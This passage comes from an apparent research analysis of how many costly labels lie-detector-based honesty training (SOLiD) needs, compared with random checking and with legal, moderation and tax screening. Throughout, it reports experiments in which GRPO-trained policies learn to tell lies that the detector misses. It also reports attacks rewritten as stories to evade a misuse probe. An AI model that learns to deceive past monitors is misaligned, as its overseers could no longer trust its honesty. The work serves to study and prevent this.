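These results are good evidence that wider training data can help, but the typical case is much closer to the break-even point. The median AUC over the eight models was 0.908, almost exactly the 0.91 that a free detector needs to break even. A simpler method, which compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, needed no training data and had a median AUC of 0.913. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

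It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the data. When Cooney trained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on a more varied set, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. That set was far smaller, and the probe read only one layer.

### Why noticing the failure takes new labels

A developer can count flags without labelling anything. If the detector flags more than a third of responses, reviewing every flag will take more labels than random checking. But the developer can't tell from the count whether the detector is bad or the model lies often. For example, the better of the two borrowed Qwen detectors flags 47.7% of responses when 10% are lies, and the Qwen detector trained on DolusChat would flag the same share if 52% were lies.

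Costly labels on 100 of the flags would show which case holds, since about 19 of those flags would be lies in the first case and about 98 in the second. Cheap labellers could not tell the two cases apart, because the lies fool them.

A threshold that is too strict for the new data is harder to notice, because missed lies lower the label count. Thresholds can be wrong even on familiar data. Cooney found that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector judges a response by its average score. When Cooney corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

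The false positive rates for the borrowed Llama and Qwen detectors depend on labels from the new task. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the true positive rate on the DolusChat data used to train the policy, where they knew which responses were lies. A developer without those labels would not know which threshold catches 90% of the lies.

In case B, a random sample of 1,000 labelled responses would contain about 100 lies and 900 truths, enough to measure a TPR of 90% to within about six percentage points and an FPR of 43% to within about three. Those 1,000 labels are a fortieth of the number that random checking needs, and the developer can keep the labelled responses for training the policy. At a lie rate of 1%, finding 100 lies would take 10,000 labels. The MASK detector for Llama would then need about 15,500 labels instead of 5,500, still far fewer than random checking needs.

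A borrowed detector that fails this test can still help train a better one. Finding each lie among the flags of the Qwen detector with a 43% FPR takes 5.3 labels instead of ten. The developer could find 3,000 lies with about 15,900 labels, train a new detector on them and review its flags with another 12,852. The total of roughly 28,800 is well below 40,000. Even with the detector that flags 67% of truthful responses, the total would be about 36,000. Both estimates are optimistic because the new training data would leave out the lies the borrowed detector missed.

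## Training experiments on whether the cheaper labels produce an honest model

The label counts so far assume that the policy cannot learn which lies the detector misses. If it can, a developer may save thousands of labels but end up with a model that lies in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this assumption by training policies on SOLiD's labels, and Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment on models up to about fifty times as large.

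### Learning from attempts and learning from fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In the first, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes eight responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Because the policy learns from its own responses, it can find a kind of lie that is rare in the training data and learn to repeat that lie if it scores well.

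Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It uses no reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training. The policy is trained on only one lie for each prompt, so it has little chance to learn which features help a lie evade the detector.

Both methods start from a reference model, which is the original model after fine-tuning on the preferred responses. A penalty keeps the policy near this starting point. In GRPO the policy maximises

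reward − β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and its default in these experiments was 0.1.

Most runs used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's threshold, which changed its TPR, and held everything else fixed. They trained policies with at least two random seeds.

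### A sharp switch from honesty to lying

Policies trained with GRPO were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. When it caught less than roughly 70% to 75%, they lied on more than 85% of prompts. DPO policies also lied more as the detector caught fewer lies, but the increase was gradual, and their rate of lying stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave examined three of the policies more closely, on 100 prompts each.

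| Training method | TPR of the detector used for labelling | Responses that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied on about 22% of prompts, so the first policy is an improvement, but a DPO policy near the 25% limit is no more honest than the original.

It is uncertain where the switch happens. Cundy and Gleave place it at about 60%, 70% and 75% in different passages, and they group their runs into bins five points wide. A developer whose detector catches 68% of lies, as theirs did at a false positive rate of 0.1%, could end up with either kind of policy.

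At that TPR, the outcome depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, many of them formulaic. As the penalty grew stronger, the share of lies fell towards zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less at a TPR of about 91%. It made no significant difference to DPO policies, which lied less than 10% of the time at a TPR of about 90% even with a very weak penalty.

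Strengthening the KL penalty or switching to DPO requires no extra labels, but each restricts what the policy can learn from training. DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models than GRPO. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using ever weaker KL penalties, and they doubt that a penalty as strong as theirs is practical for the largest models.

Nearly all the lies from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used for labelling, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold could still catch some of these lies after training, but it would also cause more false alarms.

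### Misses that follow a pattern

GRPO policies trained at a TPR near 60% lied most of the time, which the averages used to compare the two checking methods would not have predicted. At a TPR of 60%, lying earns 2 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2 on average, far less than the 1 for telling the truth, and the TPR is well above the required catch rate of one third.

A detector's misses follow a pattern, so a reward model trained on the labels can learn what the missed lies have in common and score similar lies highly. The policy then learns to tell lies of that kind.

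Cundy and Gleave measured how well a reward model can distinguish the lies a detector misses from those it catches. As a stand-in for a more powerful reward model, they used one trained on the payoffs themselves. When the detector's TPR was about 60%, this model correctly identified roughly 70% of missed lies and 80% of caught ones. Of every 100 lies in the data, it would therefore classify as missed 28 of the 40 missed lies and at most 12 of the 60 caught ones. If a policy told only lies that the model classified as missed, at least 70% of them (28 in 40) would go uncaught, and its lies would earn an average of at least 1.1, slightly more than the truth.

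This more capable reward model made the policies less honest. They became honest only when the detector's TPR was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Improving the reward model can therefore raise the TPR a detector needs to make the policies honest.

As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policies' lying rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in the reward model fully explains the increase in lying. One possible explanation is that GRPO keeps pushing the policy towards whichever kind of response scores best, so the policy may switch almost entirely to lying once the best-scoring lies score even slightly higher than truthful responses.

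### Misses at random

Under random checking, nothing systematically distinguishes the lies that escape from those that are caught, so the reward model can learn only the labellers' overall preference. If reviewers caught a random 60% of lies, labellers would prefer the truth in about 64% of pairs. This is why, by the stricter test based on labellers' preferences, a catch rate of 38% may be enough for random checking when 60% was not enough for a detector.

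Indirect evidence suggests that random errors do little harm. *MemReward* (2026) describes a system for training models on mathematics and question answering when only a fifth of the training questions have true rewards. A second network predicts the rest. Flipping 30% of the predicted rewards at random lowered the trained model's average score by only 0.72 points. Flipping half of them, which removes all information from the predictions, lowered it by 1.01 points. The model probably learned mostly from the true rewards, and the noise did not lead it towards wrong answers.

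The same experiments also show that a policy does not always exploit a predictor's mistakes. In *MemReward*, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 74.9% and 77.3% over 410 steps of GRPO. But that setting has no equivalent of a reviewer who prefers convincing falsehoods, so the policy had less incentive to exploit mistakes than in SOLiD.

SOLiD has been tested in training, but neither SOLiD study trained a policy under random checking. Cundy and Gleave only calculated the average reward for lying under random checking, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared SOLiD with variants of itself, so the case for random checking rests on that calculation.

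Researchers could test why the policies lied by keeping the TPR at 60% but choosing the missed lies at random. If the resulting policies were honest, the pattern in the misses would explain the earlier lying. If they still lied, the number of missed lies would matter, and random checking might need many more than 40,000 labels.

### The labels needed for a TPR above 90%

Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%, which raises the label count. The table shows the effect for 120,000 responses with a lie rate of 10%, with every flag reviewed. The figures for the 3,000-lie detector use measured error rates. For the 300-lie detector, only the 80% setting has measured rates, and the other two settings use the bell-curve approximation.

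| Detector | TPR | FPR | Flags to review | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lies | 91% | 1% | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| 3,000 lies | 99% | 10% | 22,680 | 52,680 |
| 300 lies | 80% | 5% | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| 300 lies | 91% | about 13% | about 24,500 | about 27,500 |
| 300 lies | 99% | about 44% | about 59,000 | about 62,000 |

Random checking needs 40,000 labels by the test of average rewards and about 45,300 by the test of preferences. At a TPR of 91%, the 300-lie detector still saves at least 12,500 labels, and the 3,000-lie detector needs about as many labels as random checking. At 99%, both detectors need more. The large saving in case C therefore shrinks by almost half if the developer wants the TPR that GRPO seems to require.

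Reviewing only a random share of the flags would lower these totals again, but neither study trained a policy that way.

On the other hand, requiring a TPR of 90% may be stricter than necessary when lies are rare. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, half of the responses were lies, so even a detector with a TPR of 91% missed about 5,300 of them. With 120,000 responses and a lie rate of 10%, a detector with a TPR of 70% would miss only 3,600. If a reward model needs a certain number of missed lies to learn the pattern, the detector with the 70% TPR might be safe.

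But Cundy and Gleave suggest that the proportion of lies caught (the TPR) matters as well as the number. When most lies are caught, a reward model tends to score an uncertain case as a caught lie, and this tendency depends on the TPR rather than the lie rate. Nobody has trained policies at a lower lie rate to see which effect is stronger. The answer could decide a close case, since the strictest threshold brings case B down to about 38,300 labels.

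### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, and adjusted β during training to keep every policy about equally far from its reference model. At a TPR of 99%, the undetected deception rate fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

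For Llama, the decline with size was statistically robust at TPRs of 80% and above. At lower TPRs it was only marginally significant and depended on the largest model. For Qwen, the decline was clear at TPRs of 90% and 99% but not significant at 70% or below. The baseline experiments generally had three seeds, but the 405-billion-parameter model and many of the variants had only one. Each evaluation used 200 prompts, so a single run with a rate of 14% has a sampling error of about five points in either direction. The fall from 34% is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

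The exact lying rates are harder to trust than their decline across model sizes. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 86% of the responses that both labelled. If it labelled 14% of truthful responses as lies, a policy that never lied could have a measured lying rate of 14%. It might also miss some lies. Either kind of error would probably affect all the model sizes, so it is unlikely to have produced the whole decline.

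The judge's instructions matter most for policies that have learned to mislead. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a TPR of 70%, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of responses as deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74.0% under the stricter ones. A human annotator reviewed the 33 responses whose labels differed and agreed with the label from the stricter instructions on 28. The policy often omitted or downplayed things, which GPT-4o tended not to count as deception under the 2025 instructions. The 2025 study may therefore have underestimated how often its policies were deceptive.

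Hollinsworth and colleagues' undetected deception rate also excludes every lie that the detector scores above 0.999, so a policy that lied often but obviously would do well on this measure. In practice, policies trained at high TPRs told few such lies.

The evaluation applies the same threshold to every policy, regardless of the threshold used in training. In the 2025 study, a threshold of 0.999 caught about 80% of lies. A detector set to catch 99% needs a lower threshold, so it would flag some of the lies that the evaluation counts as undetected. The 14% is therefore not the share of responses that would go undetected at the threshold used in training.

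### Why larger models did better

Cundy and Gleave worried that larger models would learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this happened at TPRs of 80% and below, where larger reward models were better at scoring missed lies above honest responses. They found no significant trend at higher TPRs, where there are fewer missed lies to learn from.

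A second factor worked in the opposite direction. Larger reference models told fewer undetected lies, and the KL penalty kept the trained policies close to them. In most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' regressions, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the trained policy's rate about as well as the reward model's preference for missed lies did.

The larger models may have done better partly because they lied much less than the smaller ones before any training. Still, at TPRs of 90% and above, training with SOLiD reduced the larger models' undetected deception below the level of their reference models.

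The switch between honesty and lying was also less abrupt than in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that they controlled the KL penalty differently and trained the reward model for two passes through the data instead of four. But they got nearly the same rates of undetected deception when they fixed β, which counts against the first explanation. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that a better-informed reward model makes policies more deceptive.

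### SOLiD-Defer

SOLiD-Defer, which penalises every flagged response without review, would save the most labels if it worked, including 48,600 of the 54,600 in case A.

In preliminary GRPO experiments, Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD with the cheaper labels behaved much like standard SOLiD at TPRs from 50% to 90%. The policies were mostly honest at TPRs between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, and one policy trained at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the rest. They suggest that false alarms caused this, because each truthful response that is penalised gives the reward model another example of what sets off the detector.

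This does not necessarily teach a policy to lie. If a detector caught every lie but also flagged many truths, the best strategy would be to tell the truth in a way that avoided flags. The policy would be honest, but it would have learned to avoid the detector, which could make the detector less useful for later monitoring.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find the increase in lying. At TPRs of 90% and above, both versions produced undetected deception rates of roughly 10% to 20%, though the results for SOLiD-Defer were noisy at lower TPRs. The two versions differ only in how they treat truthful responses that the detector flags, and it flagged few. Even at a TPR of 100%, the detector for the 8-billion-parameter model had an FPR of 10.3%.

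They then tried a harder case, using the detector trained on MASK. For the same model, it flagged roughly half of all truthful responses at a TPR of 99%, but SOLiD-Defer still matched the standard version. Their tentative explanation is that obviously honest responses are flagged less often than ambiguous ones and so receive more reward on average.

The payoffs suggest a simpler reason, which is that SOLiD-Defer's labels still favour honesty, although they are much noisier than standard SOLiD's. When the detector flags both responses in a pair, each is equally likely to be preferred. When it flags only the lie, labellers prefer the truth 88% of the time. If the two flags are independent, labellers would prefer the truth in about 69% of all pairs under SOLiD-Defer and about 87% under standard SOLiD.

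SOLiD-Defer removes the main drawback of borrowed detectors, which was the work of reviewing false alarms. The developer would still need some labels to set the threshold and check that the detector works on the new task.

Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious in their blog post about the study. They write that the parity is "contingent on the low false-positive rate" and warn that a mismatch between the detector's training data and the task could break it. Their test with the MASK detector is evidence against that warning, but it covers one dataset and probably few runs. With few runs, finding no statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

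DolusChat also cannot show what else SOLiD-Defer might damage. Rejecting half of all truthful responses could teach a policy to avoid whole subjects or ways of speaking. Neither study measured the effect on the quality of the policy's answers or on its general abilities.

### Training directly on the costly labels

A developer with thousands of costly labels could also skip the detector and the cheap labellers and train the policy only on responses that a trusted reviewer has judged. Cundy and Gleave raised this possibility but did not test it.

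The required catch rate would then no longer apply. Random checking needs 40,000 labels only because the costly labels have to outweigh the cheap ones, which reward lies in the rest of the data. Without the cheap labels, reviewers catch every lie in the training set, and the developer needs only enough examples for the reward model to learn to recognise lies. In DolusChat that may be few, since 300 examples were enough to train the detector in case C.

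The best evidence on how to divide such a budget comes from a different kind of task. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. In an invented currency, they could buy accurate labels for $1 each or labels from a much smaller model for $0.10 each. They trained the Llama model first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. The table gives the mix they found produced the most accurate model for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

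| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a small budget, cheap labels were the better purchase because a handful of accurate ones was too few for the model to learn the task. At $257, splitting the money about evenly between the two kinds worked best. At $1,025, spending only about 4% on cheap labels was best, and at $4,097 they were not worth buying.

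Mallen and Belrose also tried using the accurate labels on the examples the model was least certain about after training on the cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but didn't improve it at $1,025 or above. Choosing which examples to label, as SOLiD does, may therefore help most when the developer can afford only a few hundred good labels.

SOLiD's budgets are much larger than Mallen and Belrose's. Even case C uses 18,000 costly labels, over four times the amount at which accurate labels alone were best in their experiments. SOLiD's cheap labels are also worse. They favour an uncaught lie 73% of the time, while Mallen and Belrose's were right more than half the time. Both differences favour training on costly labels alone.

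Mallen and Belrose studied only classification and warn that reinforcement learning may bring additional difficulties. A reward model trained on a few thousand labels would also make mistakes, and a policy trained with GRPO could learn to exploit them as it exploits a detector's. With $4,097 of accurate labels, the classifier was still wrong on about one question in eight.

A later paper, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), compares a probe with direct training more closely. It trains a probe on 500 accurate preference labels, uses the probe to label a much larger set, and trains the policy on that set. As in SOLiD-Defer, the probe's verdicts go straight into the training data. With DPO and a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, this method beat direct training on 500 or 1,000 accurate labels but lost to direct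 training on 2,500. Each label used to train the probe was therefore worth between two and five labels used directly.

That advantage would help a developer who could afford only 500 costly labels. It matters less to one who has already bought the 30,000 in case B. However, the comparison kept the probe at 500 labels while the direct budget grew, and a probe with more labels might have stayed ahead for longer. The probe might also keep its advantage at higher budgets with other training methods, because DPO is the least tolerant of noisy labels among those tested. The experiment measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, not whether they were honest.

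Researchers could test directly for honesty on DolusChat. At a lie rate of 10%, SOLiD-Defer in case C needs 3,000 costly labels, all of them for the detector. Researchers could train one policy with that detector and another on the same 3,000 labels without the detector, then compare how often each lies.

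## Label costs in working screening systems

Lawyers, content moderators and tax authorities also use detectors to choose what people check. They too pay for labels to train the detector, for checks of what it flags and for false alarms, so we can compare their costs with SOLiD's. They use the results of these checks to improve their detectors, but not to train a model that produces the material they check, so we can't tell from their experience whether SOLiD produces an honest policy.

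### Legal document review

In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands. Lawyers label some of the documents, and a classifier trained on those labels ranks the rest. The lawyers then read down the ranking until they have found an agreed share of the relevant documents, often 80%.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, separate the cost of the training labels from the cost of the later review. If the lawyers stop training after t batches of b documents, the total is

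cost = α_p × Q_t + α_n × (b × t − Q_t) + β_p × (Q − Q_t) + β_n × (ρ_t − (Q − Q_t)).

α is the price of a label during training and β is the price afterwards, with p marking relevant documents and n irrelevant ones. Q is the number of relevant documents the lawyers must find, Q_t is the number they found during training, and ρ_t is the number of documents they must still read to find the rest. The last two terms are zero if the lawyers found at least Q relevant documents during training. Each term has a counterpart in Cundy and Gleave's formula.

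| Term | Legal review | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|
| α_p × Q_t | Relevant documents found during training | Lies found for training |
| α_n × (b × t − Q_t) | Irrelevant documents labelled during training | Truthful responses labelled in the search |
| β_p × (Q − Q_t) | Relevant documents found later | Correctly flagged lies |
| β_n × (ρ_t − (Q − Q_t)) | Irrelevant documents read later | False alarms |

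If every label costs the same, the total is b × t + ρ_t, the training labels plus the reviews. Documents found during training count towards the lawyers' target, whereas lies count only when a developer keeps the search labels for training the policy.

Yang and colleagues simulated reviews of 804,414 news articles and 274,124 emails, using existing labels in place of lawyers' judgments. The table shows when it was cheapest to stop training for one news topic. Those simulations used a fifth of the news collection and batches of 200.

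| Prices | Cheapest point to stop training | Saving over stopping at 20 batches |
|---|---|---|
| All labels cost the same | 20 batches (4,000 documents) | None |
| Training labels cost ten times as much | 9 batches (1,800 documents) | 41% |
| Training labels cost five times as much, and so do relevant documents | 6 batches (1,200 documents) | 28% |

By the twentieth batch, the lawyers would have found almost all the documents they needed. With equal prices, training until the end was therefore cheapest. The lawyers have to read the next documents anyway, and retraining the classifier on those labels improves the ranking at no extra cost.

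SOLiD does not use its flag reviews to retrain the detector. In case B, those reviews would add 9,600 confirmed lies, over three times as many as the detector had for training, though only of the kinds it already catches.

Stopping training early can save money when training labels are expensive. Law firms sometimes have senior lawyers, who can bill $1,000 an hour, label the training documents, while contract lawyers at perhaps $40 an hour review the rest. When training labels cost ten times as much as review labels, a separate review phase cut the average cost by 36% to 47%, depending on the collection. A developer who wanted top experts to label the training lies, but trusted ordinary reviewers to check the flags, would have a similar reason to prefer the 300-lie detector.

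The best amount of training also depended on the topic. For news about Burma, which was rare and easy to classify, one batch of 200 documents was enough. For metal mining, which was more common and harder, the cheapest review used 11 batches when the lawyers labelled the documents the classifier was least sure about, and 31 when they labelled the ones it ranked highest. Both examples assume that training labels cost ten times as much as later ones, and that relevant documents cost twice as much to label as irrelevant ones. Similarly, 300 examples may be enough to train a lie detector on a blatant kind of lie but too few for a subtle one.

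Pricing flag reviews and random labels separately also allows for flagged responses taking longer to judge. Little published evidence exists on such differences, but Yang and colleagues cite a finding by McDonald and colleagues that reviewers took longer over sensitive documents than over others. By our calculation, SOLiD remains cheaper in case C as long as reviewing a flag costs less than about 2.5 times as much as labelling a random response. In case B, it is cheaper only if reviewing a flag costs at least 6% less than labelling a random response. If the developer reviews only 42% of flags, the limits rise to 5.9 times the cost of a random label in case C and 2.2 times in case B.

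These simulations make detectors look better than they would in real use. Yang and colleagues calculated ρ_t with hindsight, whereas lawyers in a real review need an extra random sample to know when they have found 80% of the relevant documents. Documents also don't change in response to the review. Lawyers can miss a fifth of the relevant documents and still meet the target, but if a detector misses a fifth of lies, a policy may learn to tell lies of that kind.

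### Finding rare cases for content moderation

Most of the labels in case B are used to find lies to train on. OpenAI had a much harder version of this problem when it built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats. Finding one by labelling prompts at random would take about 5,900 labels on average.

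They tested a search method meant to require less labelling. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. Some were chosen at random, some for their high scores, and some for scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. For comparison, they ran the same three rounds with purely random samples.

| Category | Share of random samples | Share of chosen samples | Labels per example, random | Labels per example, chosen |
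|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | 40% | 29 | 2.5 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1,100 | 54 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3,300 | 150 |

Across the eight categories, choosing which samples to label found 10 to 22 times more examples per label than random sampling did. The highest figure, for hateful threats, is unreliable because 0.03% of roughly 6,000 random samples is only about two examples. The twelvefold gain for undesired content as a whole is much more reliable because it is based on about 200 examples from the random samples.

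At a lie rate of 1%, a tenfold gain would cut the number of labels needed to find 300 lies from 30,000 to 3,000. At a lie rate of 10%, the gain can't exceed tenfold, because at that point every labeled example would be a lie. Lies may also be harder to search for than threats, since a threat is usually clear from the text.

OpenAI had less success with free labels. Markov and colleagues measured accuracy on real traffic by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and close to zero for guessing when cases are very rare. For self-harm, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. The borrowed Qwen detectors failed similarly.

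They also had a language model write harmful and harmless texts and labelled each text according to its prompt, much as researchers label a lie by the instruction that produced it. The classifier got worse when they added twice as many of these examples as they had human-labelled ones. Earlier studies had found such data helpful when labels were scarce, so it may help more early in a project than later.

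Markov and colleagues regularly checked their human labels by splitting the training data in two, training a model on each half and using it to look for suspicious labels in the other half. If an audit showed that more than 30% of the suspicious labels were wrong, people relabelled all of them. Some examples therefore took two or three human judgements but would count as one label each in the SOLiD formula.

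### Probes that pass doubtful cases to a judge

Google uses activation probes in its Gemini products to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind these probes, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained its probes on 3,175 examples, about as many as Cundy and Gleave used for their main detector. Security experts labelled the short attacks, but the team apparently treated ordinary user traffic as harmless without checking it. That is reasonable when attacks are very rare, but a developer could not assume that random responses were truthful if one in ten was a lie.

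The team also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and passes those in between to a language model acting as judge. The main text reports the lowest error when the judge received about 8% of prompts, while an appendix gives about 3%. A cascade made slightly fewer errors than the judge alone, although the margins of error overlap, and used roughly a fiftieth of the compute. Because the probe takes almost no compute to run, the judge would have seen only about 2% of prompts in that cascade.

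This is close to Cundy and Gleave's suggestion of paying for a label only when the detector is uncertain. If a trusted reviewer replaced the judge, labeling 3% to 8% of 120,000 responses would take 3,600 to 9,600 labels, compared with 10,680 flag reviews in case B. The risk is that nobody reviews the lowest-scoring responses, which would include the lies of a policy that had learned to evade the probe.

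The error rates varied widely with the kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

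The probe raised almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary prompts. A lie detector might likewise raise more false alarms on truthful answers to awkward questions, so a developer should measure the false positive rate on the mix of responses that the detector will screen.

Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set thresholds. If one prompt in 1,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary, the probe would raise nearly eight false alarms for every attack it caught.

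Misses were harder to notice. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts but flagged only 0.5% of harmless long ones, so anyone counting flags would have thought it was working well. Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe designed to find the most suspicious short stretch of text missed only 3% of attacks, without any long training examples. A developer whose detector fails on new material should try a different design before buying more labels.

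People screened by a misuse detector can adapt to it. When a language model rewrote each attack as a story, the probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, with only one attempt per attack. Training a policy would put a detector under far more persistent pressure.

### Random and targeted tax audits

Tax audits are the closest match to lie detection because taxpayers respond to the chance of being caught. Each year the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits a random sample of returns for research. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the models that select later audits. The research audits correspond to the search for lies to train the detector on, and the later audits correspond to reviews of the detector's flags. Audits that leave the tax owed unchanged correspond to false alarms.

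GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the research audit sample at about 4,000 returns for each of the tax years 2017 and 2018, 8,000 for 2019, 1,500 for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS opened 335,000 audits of all kinds in 2024 and 205,000 in 2025, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service figures reported by Money. Research audits are therefore about 1% to 2% of the total, though the years don't match exactly and research audits are unusually thorough. In SOLiD, the search takes 17% of the labels in case C and 74% in case B, so the IRS can spread its training data over far more checks than SOLiD can.

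Only some audits depend on this training data. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), the IRS used a score trained on research audits to select about 29% of the field audits that its small-business and self-employed division closed in 2023.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014 to measure the gain from targeting audits. Each method could select 600 returns a year and received the results a year later. The last column shows the error in each method's estimate of average underpayment.

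| Method | Unpaid tax found | Audits with no change | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |
| Random, weighted towards risky returns | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% |

Targeting found 3.4 times as much money, but the share of audits that found an error rose only from 47% to 64%. The model was designed to find large sums rather than as many errors as possible. Because nearly half of random audits already found an error, even perfect targeting could only about double the share. OpenAI's twelvefold gain came from traffic in which 3.4% of samples were undesired. The SOLiD cases also show a larger gain when lies are rarer. One flag review replaces two random checks when half of responses are lies, and nine in case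 B, where lies are less common. The tax figures may understate the gain somewhat, because every method used random selection for the first two years.

Auditing only the most suspicious returns gave a poor picture of taxpayers as a whole, and a developer who labelled only flags would misjudge the lie rate in the same way. The last method in the table avoids this by giving every return a known chance of audit, with higher chances for riskier returns. It then estimates the average as

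estimate = (1 / N) × Σ (r_i / p_i),

where N is the number of returns, r_i the unpaid tax found on audited return i, and p_i the chance that the method would audit it. A return with a one-in-fifty chance counts for fifty returns. The estimate is right on average but noisy, with a standard deviation of 31%, compared with 15% for purely random audits.

A developer could use detector scores in the same way, and then every lie would have some chance of being caught. But reviewers would have to check more than a third of low-scoring responses to remove the incentive for low-scoring lies, and that would take almost as many labels as random checking.

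The IRS has also built models that need no audit results. They predict each line of a return from the other lines and look for large differences. Like a borrowed lie detector, such a model needs no new labels for training, but somebody still has to check whether it works. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for showing whether its new models did better than the old methods. In a pilot, one of them brought in more tax per hour of audit but also led to more audits that left the return unchanged. In SOLiD every lie counts the same, so there is no equivalent of an unusually large tax bill, and a similar rise in fruitless audits would mean more labels per lie caught. The number of models to check is growing. GAO (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022.

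Even expert auditors miss a great deal. The IRS adjusts its estimates for errors it believes its auditors overlooked, and GAO reports that this adjustment raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. By that estimate, the auditors found only about 52% of the underreporting.

If costly labellers recognised only 52% of the lies they reviewed, random checking would have to cover about 64% of responses to catch the required third of lies, which would take 76,700 labels. In case C, finding 300 recognised lies would take about 5,750 labels, and SOLiD would need about 20,750 in total. SOLiD's advantage in labels would grow, but its catch rate would fall from 80% to 42%, not far above the required third. This assumes that the detector works as well as before, even though some of its "truthful" training examples would be lies. If reviewers always overlooked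 the same kinds of lie, a policy could learn to tell those lies under random checking too.

Audits seem to influence even people who are never audited. TIGTA cites research by Alan Plumley that found "strong evidence" that audits encourage voluntary compliance. This fits the idea behind the required catch rate.

A tax authority can also raise the penalty, but that would help much less in SOLiD. By the test of average rewards, lowering the reward for a caught lie from −1 to −8 would cut the required catch rate from one third to 10%. But the reward model is trained on labellers' choices, and the most a labeller can do is reject every caught lie. By the test of preferences, the required rate would fall only from 38% to about 32%.

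Taxpayers also learn about the detector slowly, because most file one return a year and the IRS keeps the details of its selection models secret. A policy trained with GRPO receives scores for eight responses to every prompt, so training has far more chances to reinforce lies that go unpunished.
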